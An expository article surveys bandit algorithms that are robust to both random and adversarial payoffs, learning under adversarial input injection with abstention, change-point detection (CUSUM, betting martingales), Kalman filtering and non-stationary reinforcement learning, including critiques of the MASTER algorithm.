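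The model covers a single round. An agent can estimate β from many rounds, but only by assuming that β and the bandit's habits stay the same. An opponent who behaves indifferently while the agent is testing and attacks later violates this assumption.

### Assume chance and watch for trouble

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could come close to Exp3's guarantee against an adversary and to UCB's with random payoffs. Their algorithm, SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal), starts by assuming that payoffs are random. For two options and an oblivious adversary, it works as follows:

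1. Choose between the options by tossing a fair coin until one of them is clearly ahead. Call the number of rounds this takes τ.
2. From then on, mostly choose the leader, but try the other option with probability τ/(2t) in round t.
3. After each of these later rounds, check several conditions that random payoffs would almost certainly satisfy. If one fails, switch permanently to a version of Exp3.

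If the first step takes 1,000 rounds out of a million, the algorithm tries the trailing option only about 3,450 times in the remaining 999,000.

One condition requires the leader's estimated lead to stay close to its value at the end of the first step. Another compares two averages for each option. The plain average uses the payoffs that the learner received. The weighted average corrects, as Exp3 does, for how often the learner tries the option, so it estimates the option's average payoff over all rounds. With random payoffs, both averages estimate the same number.

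Now suppose the trailing option gives an average reward of 0.3 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.7 afterwards. By round 10,000, the weighted average is about 0.66. The plain average is about 0.58, because the learner made nearly a third of its tries in the first 1,000 rounds. A large enough gap between the two averages triggers the switch.

These conditions only have to ensure that even an adversary cannot have caused much regret while they hold. They do not have to establish that the payoffs are random. To stay undetected, an adversary must behave so much like chance that it does little damage. Random payoffs must also satisfy the conditions, which is hard to ensure because the learner has few observations of the trailing option. Bubeck and Slivkins call it "surprising and unexpected" that both requirements can be met.

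With K options and n rounds, SAO's regret is of order √(Kn) against an adversary and K(ln n)²/Δ with random payoffs, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best. Both rates omit further logarithmic factors.

Bubeck and Slivkins describe the algorithm as a theoretical proof of concept, and the constants in their simplified version support that description. The coin-tossing ends when one estimated average leads the other by 288·ln(n)/√t. In the last of a million rounds, this threshold is still about 4, but the two averages can never differ by more than 2, so the algorithm would toss a coin in every round.

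### One rule for both settings

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, give an algorithm that runs no tests and never switches. It estimates each option's total loss in the same way as Exp3. If L̂ᵢ is the estimated total loss of option i, the algorithm picks that option with probability

wᵢ = 4 / (η(L̂ᵢ − x))².

Here η is 2/√t in round t, and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm finds x numerically in a few steps.

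To see why the formula suits random payoffs, consider how often a learner should try an option that is worse than the best one by Δ. If it does so with probability 1/(Δ²t) in round t, the tries add up to about (ln T)/Δ² over T rounds. UCB makes about as many, so the regret grows at the same rate as UCB's. More tries would waste payoffs, and fewer would leave too high a risk that the learner has mistaken which option is best. With random payoffs, the inferior option's total loss exceeds the best one's by about Δt, and the formula gives

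4/(ηΔt)² = 1/(Δ²t).

The learner gets this rate without being given Δ. If Δ is 0.1 and t is 10,000, the formula gives the inferior option a probability of about 0.008, so the learner tries it about once in 120 rounds. Hedge's exponential weights with the same η would give it a probability of about two in a billion, and a learner that had settled on the wrong option would be very slow to detect the error.

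The proof that the algorithm works in both settings uses a single bound. Up to a constant c, the total regret is at most the sum over all rounds of

(1/√t)·(√w₁ + … + √w_K).

Against an adversary, the sum in brackets is at most √K, which it reaches when the probabilities are equal. Summing over the rounds gives a regret of at most 2c√(KT).

With random payoffs, the probabilities cannot stay equal for long without causing regret of their own. Take two options, and let w be the probability of picking the inferior one. The regret R is then exactly the sum of Δw over the rounds. A refined version of the bound drops the better option's term, apart from a small correction. Writing R as 2R − R, and using the bound for 2R and the exact expression for R, gives

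R ≤ sum over t of (2c√w/√t − Δw).

No value of w makes the expression in brackets larger than c²/(Δt), so the regret is at most about (c²/Δ)·ln T.

For two options with a gap of 0.1, the full theorem gives these limits:

| Rounds | Any payoffs | Random payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,658 | 747 |
| 100 million | 56,570 | 950 |

A variant with less noisy loss estimates comes within a factor of 2 of the best possible long-run rate with random payoffs, and within a factor of 15 of the best possible worst-case rate. Hu and colleagues' COMPASS-Hedge is the counterpart for learners who see the loss of every option.

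The same proof covers environments between the two extremes. If an adversary can alter otherwise random losses by a total of C, the additional regret grows only with the square root of C once C is large, so a hundred times as much tampering causes about ten times as much additional regret. The proof also covers an adversary who moves all the losses up and down together but leaves the gaps between options unchanged. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations of this last case, the regret of both UCB and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Thompson sampling is a popular method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far.

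Some cases remain open. The proof for random payoffs requires a single best option, although simulations suggest that ties do not worsen performance. Zimmert and Seldin report that they could not prove logarithmic regret when the tampering grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that their earlier proof for this case was wrong.

### Why no test can confirm randomness

A test can make it very implausible that payoffs have been random, but no test can establish that they will stay random. An opponent can generate payoffs by the same random process as nature for 10,000 rounds and attack in round 10,001. Every possible record of the first 10,000 rounds is exactly as likely with the opponent as without, so no analysis of that record can tell the two apart. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent can delay the attack for any number of rounds.

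Rejecting randomness is easier but not certain, since a fair coin can come up heads 20 times in a row. A failed test also doesn't show that an opponent is the cause, because payoffs that drift with no opponent involved can fail it too. Tests for change have the same two limitations.

A learner can therefore never stop checking, and each check tends to lower its reward because it means trying an option that looks inferior. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, work out how many checks a learner needs. Suppose that option 1 always yields 0.5 and option 2 yields 1 with probability 3/8. A learner with low regret on random payoffs seldom tries option 2. If we divide the n rounds of the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before, we get on the order of ln n phases. So if the learner tries option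 2 only about ln n times in total, there must be a phase in which it expects to try it no more than a few times.

The adversary starts its attack in that phase by raising option 2's chance of paying to 5/8. Option 2 is now the better choice, but the learner may not notice. Even if the learner tries it ten times, there is about a one in eight chance that it pays four times or fewer, a result the learner would expect if nothing had changed. If the learner misses the change for the whole phase, it loses more than it could have gained in all the earlier phases, because this phase is longer than all of them put together.

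A learner who does notice could switch to option 2 and do better than either fixed option, making up for the runs in which it noticed nothing. An adaptive adversary prevents this by watching how often the learner tries option 2. As soon as the tries exceed a small limit, the adversary lowers the chance back to 3/8. The learner's expected regret then grows faster than n^0.9, for example, which is far above √n for large n.

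The theorem shows that no algorithm whose regret on random payoffs grows more slowly than (ln n)² can keep its expected regret against an adaptive adversary near √n. For a million rounds, ln n is about 14 and (ln n)² about 191. SAO's extra logarithm is therefore unavoidable for any algorithm with the same protection against an adaptive adversary.

Tsallis-INF does not contradict this, because its guarantee is for *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner with the option that is best on average over all possible runs of the game. Expected regret compares it with the best option in each run. Suppose an adversary tosses a coin before the game to decide which of two options gives a reward of 1 in every round and which gives 0. Over n rounds, each option gives an average total reward of n/2 across the runs, so a learner who collects n/2 has a pseudo-regret of zero. Its expected regret is n/2,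 because in every run one of the options gives n. The two measures are the same when the rewards are fixed in advance without any randomness.

Auer and Chiang also give an algorithm with a pseudo-regret of order ln n on random payoffs and about √n against an adversary. It uses weak tests, each of which can give a false alarm or miss a change with a probability that stays fixed over time. The algorithm therefore treats an option as non-random only after about ln n alarms. If false alarms were independent and each had a probability of 1/4, ten in a row would have a probability of about one in a million.

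### Naming the best option

Some learners are judged only on their final answer. For example, a law-enforcement agency might observe one target per week and pick one for a thorough investigation at the end of the year. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has n rounds to try K options and must then name the one with the highest total payoff. They prove that no learner can have the best possible error rate both when payoffs are random and when an adversary chooses them. The result dates from 2018, and the new version adds computer-checked proofs of the main theorems.

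With random payoffs, the learner should quickly drop options that do badly and concentrate on the close contenders. Suppose there are 100 options, of which the best pays 0.5 on average, the second 0.4, and the others 0.1. A learner that tries all the options equally often needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to K/Δ², where K is the number of options and Δ is the gap between the best two. Here K/Δ² is 10,000. For a learner that drops weak options early, the number of rounds is roughly proportional to the largest value of k/Δₖ², where Δₖ is the gap between the best option and the one ranked k-th. Here that value is 625, so this learner needs about 16 times fewer rounds.

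An adversary can exploit the habit of dropping options early. In a game of 10,000 rounds, suppose that the learner gives up on one of the weak options after five tries. In the first version of the game, this option pays 0.1 on average in the first half, as it seems to. In the second version, it pays 0.3. In the second half of both versions, it pays exactly 0.3 per round and all the other options pay nothing. The totals are then as follows:

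| Option | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Usually best | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Dropped early | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The right answer depends on which version the learner is in, and the only evidence is the five early tries. Later observations don't help because the second halves are identical. If each payoff is 0 or 1, an option that pays 0.3 on average pays at most once in five tries more than half the time, so these tries are weak evidence. A learner that always picks options uniformly at random tries the dropped option about 50 times in the first half, and sees about 5 payoffs of 1 in one version and 15 in the other.

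Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this construction to show that uniform random choice is essentially optimal against an adversary, because any option the learner neglects may be the one that matters. For some problems with random payoffs, a learner can have both guarantees. The paper gives an algorithm whose error rate is within logarithmic factors of the best possible for a learner that is also safe against an adversary.

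The contrast with Tsallis-INF arises from the learner's goal. A learner seeking low regret only has to keep its own payoffs from falling too far behind those of the best option, and it can still switch when a neglected option improves. A learner who must name the best option needs to know each option's total payoff, including payoffs from rounds that are already over.

### Streams that mix random and injected inputs

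So far, the payoffs have been mostly random or mostly under an adversary's control. A medical classifier might instead see a stream of ordinary patients with some strange cases mixed in. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, propose a model for such streams in which the learner may decline to answer. An unknown rule from a known class determines all the labels, and ordinary inputs are independent draws from a fixed "clean" distribution. In each round:

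1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it doesn't, nature draws a clean input.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and either predicts the label or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label.

The learner's error is the number of wrong predictions it makes on clean and injected inputs, plus the number of times it abstains on clean inputs. Abstentions on injected inputs do not count. The adversary may inject any number of inputs but cannot falsify labels.

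The algorithms of Goel and colleagues measure how uncertain the learner is about the label and how much it would learn from being wrong. The learner doesn't have to work out which inputs the adversary injected. Goel and colleagues point out that this is close to impossible from a single input, and the learner never finds out afterwards.

For example, if labels follow a threshold rule and the learner can't abstain, an adversary can cause 1,000 errors in 1,000 rounds by always asking about the middle of the interval of possible cut-offs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that can abstain and knows that clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The algorithm gives every interval a score, which in this case is 1 plus 1,000 times its length. For each input, the learner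 calculates the score that would follow from each of the two possible labels. If both scores are above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher score.

The first score is 1,001. If the adversary asks about 0.5, either label would leave a score of 501, so the learner predicts and gets it wrong. Each of the next nine questions about the middle of the interval also causes an error, and each error halves the interval. After ten errors, the interval is 1/1,024 wide and its score is about 1.98. Another question about the middle would leave a score of about 1.49 with either label, which is just above three quarters of 1.98, so the learner abstains. The adversary can repeat such questions for the remaining 990 rounds without causing another error. Fewer than one in a thousand clean inputs fall inside so short an interval, so the expected number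 of abstentions on clean inputs is less than one over the whole game.

For other classes, the score uses the probability that the rules still in play can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way. It multiplies this probability by βᵏ, where β is a number the learner chooses, and adds up the results for all k from 0 to the VC dimension d. The score starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1. Each error cuts it by at least a quarter, so the number of errors is at most

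d·ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

The learner abstains on each clean input with probability at most 2/β. If β equals the number of rounds T, the expected number of these abstentions is at most two. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound on errors is 24 for d = 1 and 240 for d = 10. The 2023 algorithm had a bound of order d² ln T. The new bound is of order d ln T, as Goel and colleagues had conjectured, and it holds even against an adaptive adversary.

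All this requires the learner to know the clean distribution. A learner that doesn't know it cannot simply estimate it from past inputs, because the adversary may have inserted many copies of a single input. Goel and colleagues found an algorithm with an error of about √T for classes of VC dimension 1 and for a few others. Yu and Blanchard later covered every class with finite VC dimension, but with an error of order T^(3/4) and only against an oblivious adversary.

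Blanchard and colleagues have now settled the oblivious case. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, their algorithm makes on the order of T^α errors and abstains on at most about d·T^(1−α) clean inputs. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 rounds and d = 1, the learner can make about 100 errors and abstain on about 100 clean inputs, or make about 10 errors and abstain on about 1,000.

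A simplified version of their lower bound shows why a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution does so much worse. Suppose that 10,000 inputs arrive in 100 batches of 100. Each batch contains one positive input, and the learner can't tell in advance which one it is. One batch is clean, and the adversary has made the other 99 look like it. A learner that always answers "negative" makes one error per batch, or 100 in total. A learner that abstains until the positive input turns up makes no errors, but abstains about 50 times per batch, including the clean one. Either way, the number of errors plus abstentions on clean inputs is of the order of √T, where T is the number of inputs. If the learner knew the clean distribution, it could recognise the clean batch and abstain without penalty in all the others.

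The algorithm keeps essentially the same guarantee if the learner doesn't see the correct label after abstaining, as when a bank never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. The theory is less complete for adaptive adversaries. Blanchard and colleagues have bounds for certain classes, including linear classifiers, but with p input variables and T rounds these bounds contain the factor p⁵(ln T)⁵. With ten variables and a million rounds, this factor is about 50 billion, so the bound is far from useful at that scale.

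The model suits situations in which abstaining returns the learner to an acceptable default. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next and starts work on it early. If it abstains, it waits as an ordinary processor would, so an attacker who feeds it strange inputs gains nothing. But if a hospital passes every strange case to a doctor, an attacker who can inject unlimited cases could use up all of the doctor's time without causing an error that the model counts.

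## Theorems on detecting change and forgetting the past

In a non-stationary environment, the rules change, but not in response to the learner. The learner can watch for changes and discard its old data when it detects one, or it can always give older data less weight, without trying to detect changes.

### The CUSUM detector

Suppose a machine fills bottles. The amounts scatter around a target with a standard deviation of 1 ml, and when a valve wears out, the average rises by 1 ml. An inspector wants to find out soon after this happens, without stopping the machine too often for nothing. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score:

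1. Start the score at 0.
2. For each new bottle, divide the probability of its contents with a worn valve by their probability with a sound valve, and add the logarithm of this ratio to the score.
3. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

Here, step 2 amounts to adding the number of millilitres above the target to the score and subtracting 0.5. A bottle 2 ml over target raises the score by 1.5, and a bottle exactly on target lowers it by 0.5. With a sound valve, the score tends to fall by 0.5 per bottle, so it stays near 0. With a worn valve, it tends to rise by 0.5 per bottle.

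CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so engineers control γ, the average number of observations before one occurs. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that this average is at least e^h for a threshold of h, so a threshold of ln γ is high enough. For one false alarm per 10,000 bottles, the threshold is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. After the valve wears out, the score takes about 9.2/0.5, or 18, bottles to reach that threshold.

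In general, the delay is about ln(γ)/D. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change, which measures how much evidence one observation provides on average. For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by k standard deviations, D is k²/2. The approximate delays are then:

| Size of shift | One false alarm per 10,000 | One false alarm per million |
|---|---|---|
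| 1 standard deviation | 18 | 28 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 74 | 111 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,842 | 2,763 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half, but a shift a tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect.

No detector can do much better than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no detector has the shortest expected delay for every possible time of change. An inspector who lowers the threshold around the five-hundredth bottle, for example, finds changes there sooner but needs a higher threshold elsewhere to keep the same rate of false alarms. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed judging detectors by their expected delay in the worst case, over all times of change and all possible data before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a score of 0 when the change arrives.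 By Lorden's measure, CUSUM is the best possible detector for every γ, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). Pollak's criterion averages over the earlier data instead of assuming the worst. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same lower limit on expected delay under this criterion, about ln(γ)/D when γ is large.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this limit to language models, where the change is the point at which a model starts to make things up. It estimates D at about 3.5 per token (a token is a word or part of one). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the fastest possible detector would need about 1.3 tokens to detect the change, but it would raise about ten false alarms in an accurate text of 1,000 tokens. With one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, it would need about 2.6. The estimate of D depends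 on a simplified statistical model of the signals the detector uses.

### Betting against stability

To use CUSUM, the inspector must know how the data behave both before and after the change, but testing by betting requires neither. It tests the hypothesis that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d. data) are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. If someone picks a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases and keeps tossing it, early heads make later heads more likely, yet every ordering of the same results is equally likely. De Finetti's theorem says that exchangeable data always behave like tosses of a coin from such a bag, and *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) uses it to treat a test of exchangeability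 as a test of whether the data are i.i.d.

Suppose a shop records its delivery times. For each new delivery, it calculates the share of deliveries so far, including the new one, that took at least as long, breaking ties at random. If four of the previous 99 deliveries took longer than the hundredth, this share, called a conformal p-value, is 0.05. If the times are exchangeable, the new delivery is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lasting slowdown produces more small p-values than an even spread would.

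*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes the test as a game in which a player starts with a capital of 1 and never risks bankruptcy. In a simple version, the player's capital grows by half when the p-value is below 0.5 and shrinks by half otherwise. If the data are exchangeable, the two outcomes are equally likely and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching a capital of C is then at most 1/C. If the capital reaches 100, the shop can reject exchangeability at the 1 per cent level. The shop can check after every delivery and stop at any time, whereas an ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone repeats it until it rejects.

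Suppose that after 100 normal deliveries, every delivery takes longer than any of those 100. The next 100 p-values are all below 0.5. A player with a capital of 1 when the slowdown begins passes 100 after 12 deliveries, since 1.5¹² is about 130. But a player who has bet from the beginning has typically won 50 bets and lost 50, which leaves less than a millionth of the original capital. This player needs 47 slow deliveries to pass 100. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) likewise observes that all of its betting strategies lose capital while the data remain exchangeable.

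CUSUM avoids the problem by resetting its score to 0. In betting terms, its score is the logarithm of the capital a player would have if they had started betting at what turned out to be the best moment. But CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, whereas the original player has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising one.

The evidence from a change also fades, because slow deliveries stop being unusual as they accumulate, and the p-values spread out evenly again. If only five deliveries preceded the slowdown, the player can count on five wins, enough to raise a capital of 1 to about 8. A change that comes soon after the start can therefore remain undetected forever.

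The player has to bet on p-values because no useful bet on the observations themselves is fair for all exchangeable data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) states the general result. For example, tosses of a coin are exchangeable whatever its bias, but a bet on heads that is fair when the chance of heads is 30 per cent is not fair when it is 70 per cent. The only bet that is fair in both cases pays the same on heads and tails, so it can never make money.

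The guarantee also depends on where the scores come from. A learner that keeps updating may score early and late observations by different criteria, so its scores can change even if the environment doesn't. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how informative the test is when the learner being monitored produces the scores.

### The Kalman filter

A learner can also forget gradually, without testing for change. The *Kalman filter* is the best way to do this if the true value takes a normally distributed random step in each round and the outcomes scatter normally around it. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* uses this model to separate volatility, the variance v of the steps, from noise, the variance s of the scatter. The filter keeps an estimate of the true value and a variance w for its uncertainty about that estimate. In each round,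 the learner does the following:

1. Add v to w, because the true value may have moved.
2. Set the learning rate to w/(w + s).
3. Observe the outcome and move the estimate by that fraction of the prediction error.
4. Multiply w by 1 minus the learning rate, because the outcome has reduced the uncertainty.

A learner that starts with no idea of the true value has a first learning rate of 1. Without volatility, the later rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the estimate is simply the average of all the outcomes. With volatility, the learning rate stops falling once step 1 adds as much uncertainty as step 4 removes. The steady rate α satisfies

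α²/(1 − α) = v/s.

| Volatility variance v | Noise variance s | Steady learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.05 |

Volatility raises the learning rate because it makes old outcomes less relevant, and noise lowers it because it makes each new outcome less informative. The learning rate depends only on the ratio of the two variances, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* points out. If both variances are four times as large, the learning rate stays the same.

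The learner has to know v and s, or estimate them. Estimating them is difficult because both make the outcomes vary more. However, only the effect of v grows with the time between outcomes. The difference between two outcomes k rounds apart has variance kv + 2s. If v is 0.01 and s is 1, this variance is 2.01 for neighbouring outcomes and 3 for outcomes 100 rounds apart. If v is 2 and s is 0.005, it is again 2.01 for neighbouring outcomes, but about 200 for those 100 rounds apart. The best steady learning rate is about 0.10 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. A learner that looks only at how much each outcome differs from the last cannot tell which rate to use. Psychologists have tested whether people can tell the two kinds of variation apart.

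With the best learning rate, the variance of the estimate's error settles at αs. When volatility is low, this is roughly √(vs), so reducing the volatility variance v by a factor of 100 reduces the error variance by a factor of about ten. Lee and colleagues found similar scaling for organisms in a world that flips abruptly. With the best memory length, the mismatch between organism and world is ten times smaller when flips are a hundred times rarer.

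The Kalman filter adapts slowly to rare, large jumps. Suppose the steady learning rate is 0.10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the true value jumps by 10. The filter needs about 23 rounds to close nine tenths of the gap. A detector would find such a jump almost at once, and the learner could then restart. With slow drift, however, there may never be a clear time to restart, and continuous forgetting works better.

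### How dynamic regret grows

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option in each round. When payoffs are random, the best option is the one with the highest expected payoff in that round. No learner can keep dynamic regret low in every environment. If a fair coin decides before each round which of two options wins, every learner picks the losing option in half the rounds on average, while the best option in each round always wins. Useful bounds therefore depend on how much the environment changes.

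Suppose that payoffs follow L different rules in turn over T rounds, and that someone tells the learner when each change happens. The learner can restart a stationary algorithm each time. Such algorithms have regret of order √n over n rounds, so L stretches of T/L rounds each give a total of order

L·√(T/L) = √(LT).

With a million rounds and 100 rules, this is about 10,000.

If payoffs drift in every round, L equals T and this bound is useless. A better measure of change is then Δ, the sum of the largest changes in any option's expected payoff from each round to the next. If a learner restarts every B rounds, starting afresh adds regret of about √B per block, or T/√B in total, and using outdated information adds at most about BΔ. The two are equal when B is (T/Δ)^(2/3), which gives a total of order Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With a million rounds and Δ = 1, the learner should restart about every 10,000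 rounds, and its regret is again of order 10,000. The exponent 2/3 is the same as in the window-length problem. If payoffs keep drifting by 0.001 per round, Δ is 0.001T and the regret is about 0.1T, so the average regret per round never falls to zero.

### MASTER

These calculations require the learner to know when the changes happen, or how large they are in total. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed a method that requires neither. The method is called MASTER, and it can use any base algorithm for stationary environments that meets some mild conditions, including UCB. It works as follows:

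1. Divide the game into blocks, and start a copy of the base algorithm that is meant to last for the whole block.
2. Divide each block into shorter intervals of every length that is a power of two. For each interval, decide at random whether to start a new copy there.
3. In each round, follow and update only the copy with the shortest planned duration, and pause the others.
4. Check for changes. If a test detects one, discard all the copies and start again.

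A block of 1,024 rounds, for example, contains 16 intervals of 64 rounds. If the base algorithm's average regret after t rounds shrinks like 1/√t, MASTER starts a copy of the algorithm in each interval with probability 1/4. New copies start with no preference among the options, so they try ones that an older copy has stopped choosing. Short copies detect large changes quickly, and longer copies can detect smaller changes.

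Both tests use each copy's optimistic estimate of the best available payoff. For UCB, this is the highest value, across all options, of the average payoff plus the margin for uncertainty. The first test detects a change if a copy's average payoff is far above the lowest optimistic estimate in the block, which means some option has improved. The second detects a change if payoffs since the start of the block average far below the optimistic estimates, which means the option in use has become worse.

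Wei and Luo's theorem gives a dynamic regret of order

min(√(LT), Δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate even for a learner that knows L and Δ. For bandit problems, Wei and Luo credit two papers from 2019, by Auer, Gajane and Ortner and by Chen and colleagues, with the first near-optimal bounds that require no such knowledge. MASTER was supposed to extend them to *reinforcement learning* in general, where an action can also affect the situation in which the learner finds itself next. Earlier methods in such settings restarted at fixed intervals, used a sliding window or gradually discounted old data. Even with L known, they achieved at best L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is about 46,000 for a million rounds and 100 rules, against 10,000 for √(LT).

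### MASTER at realistic horizons

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put numbers into MASTER's tests. The second test detects a change after t rounds of a block if the average shortfall is at least

18·(log₂T + 1)·ln(T/δ)·ρ(t).

Here δ is a probability of error, and ρ(t) is the base algorithm's average regret, which the theory requires to be at least 1/√t. Over 100,000 rounds, this threshold is never below 11.5, even under the most favourable assumptions. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the average shortfall cannot exceed 1 and never reaches the threshold in that time. The first test's threshold is three times as high.

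Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that a game must last at least 1.24 billion rounds before MASTER can cross both thresholds. By the same arithmetic, the second test alone needs at least about 80 million rounds. With the functions that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the requirement for the simplest two-option problem is 143 billion rounds. The regret bound is also useful only for very long games. For a million rounds, the bound with its constants and logarithms is about 1.4 billion, although no learner can lose more than a million. The bound falls below the number of rounds only when a game lasts more than about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

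In simulations with five options, Gerogiannis and colleagues compared MASTER with two other approaches. One restarts a bandit algorithm at random times. The other restarts it when a change detector finds that an option's average payoff has shifted. In one set of problems, payoffs changed by between 0.1 and 0.4. In another, the worst option became the best by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05. The table shows the average number of changes that MASTER and one of the change detectors declared over 100,000 rounds:

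| Actual changes | MASTER | Detector, large changes | Detector, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |
| 3,163 | 0 | 98.5 | 148.4 |

MASTER never declared a change in 4,000 runs of each problem. On problems with large changes, its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarts with 5 per cent probability each round. Tuning the random restarts to the true rate of change gave better results, and the methods with change detectors did best in nearly every case. The detector still missed most small changes, and when changes came about every 32 rounds, it missed most large ones too. The counts in the table can also include false alarms.

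The arithmetic on the thresholds is stronger evidence against MASTER than the simulations, because it does not depend on which problems are simulated. A user could lower the thresholds until the tests responded to real changes, but Wei and Luo's proof would no longer apply.

A later paper, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), reports an error in the proof itself. MASTER uses independent random draws to decide where to start new copies. According to *DARLING*, a central lemma calculates the probability of a new copy given another event without accounting for how that event changes the probabilities. This is like assuming that a coin has a one in two chance of having landed heads after learning something that depends on the toss. The main text calls the regret bound invalid and says that, to the authors' knowledge, the error cannot be repaired. The appendix says more cautiously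 that the bound could be invalid unless someone proves it by a completely different approach. For now, the error leaves the guarantee unsupported in the settings where MASTER was the main advance, though it does not show that the bound is false.

### Detecting changes in payoffs directly

Newer methods by the same group test for changes in payoffs instead of checking whether a learner has done worse than its regret bound allows. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a stationary bandit algorithm, a change detector and a schedule of forced trials. With five options, for instance, the learner might repeat a cycle of trying each option once and then following the bandit algorithm for 95 rounds. The detector uses only the results of the forced trials. When it finds a change, the learner discards everything and starts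 again.

Without the forced trials, the learner could miss an improvement in an option it has stopped trying. These trials don't always have to include every option. If payoffs depend linearly on ten unknown numbers, ten suitably chosen options are enough, even if thousands are available, because any change in those numbers alters the payoff of at least one of the ten.

One suitable detector is the *generalised likelihood ratio* test, which does not need to know the payoffs before or after the change. It splits an option's record at every possible point and measures how far the averages on each side are from the overall average. For a record of n payoffs split after the first k, the score is

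k·KL(first average, overall average) + (n − k)·KL(second average, overall average).

Suppose an option paid in 40 per cent of its first 50 trials and 70 per cent of the next 50. The overall average is 55 per cent and the score is about 4.6. *DARLING* uses a threshold of ln(n^1.5/δ), where n is the total number of trials and δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. With δ = 0.01 the threshold is 11.5, so the test does not detect the change. If each half of the record has 150 trials, the score is 13.9 and the threshold is 13.2, so the test detects the change.

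If the learner makes one forced trial of each option per 100 rounds, however, 150 trials take 15,000 rounds. Because of this delay, the main condition in the 2026 theorem is that changes must be large enough to detect and far enough apart. Under this condition, the combined method has about the same regret as a learner that restarts at exactly the right times, and it does not need to know the number, size or timing of the changes. But the theorem gives no guarantee if changes are too small or too frequent, cases that Wei and Luo's theorem was also meant to cover. The 2026 theorem also requires that changes do not depend on the learner, because an opponent who knew the schedule could alter all the payoffs except those in the forced trials.

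*DARLING* extends the method to reinforcement learning. From time to time, the learner spends a whole episode choosing actions at random. It uses the results to test whether payoffs have changed and whether the same action in the same situation now leads somewhere else. The theorem requires random actions to reach every situation with at least some minimum probability, because the learner could otherwise miss a change in a situation it never visits.

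The paper also proves a lower limit on dynamic regret. For S situations, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes, no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret below the order of

√(SAH³NT).

The new method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors when its conditions hold. Even if the proof of MASTER's published bound were correct, the bound would be H times this rate, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

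In simulations on ten test problems with 50,000 episodes each, the new method earned more reward than every competing method when changes were abrupt, and did well under gradual drift. Almost all of these problems violated the theorem's conditions, so the method seems to work in more settings than the theorem covers, but so far this evidence comes from the group that developed it.

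## Arguments about choice without trusted probabilities

Regret bounds and change detectors protect a learner only over many rounds. Someone deciding whether to sign a contract or lend money to a stranger may get only one round, and may not know whether the terms reflect chance, a changing market or an attempt to cheat. Decision theorists disagree about what is rational in this situation.

### Small worlds and Knightian uncertainty

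The standard advice is to list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if they were following this advice. But he limited the advice to *small worlds*, in which the agent can list in advance every state that might occur and the consequence of every action in each state. A lottery is a small world, but Savage thought a game of chess and a picnic were not. Chess has around 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many to compare, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong at a picnic.

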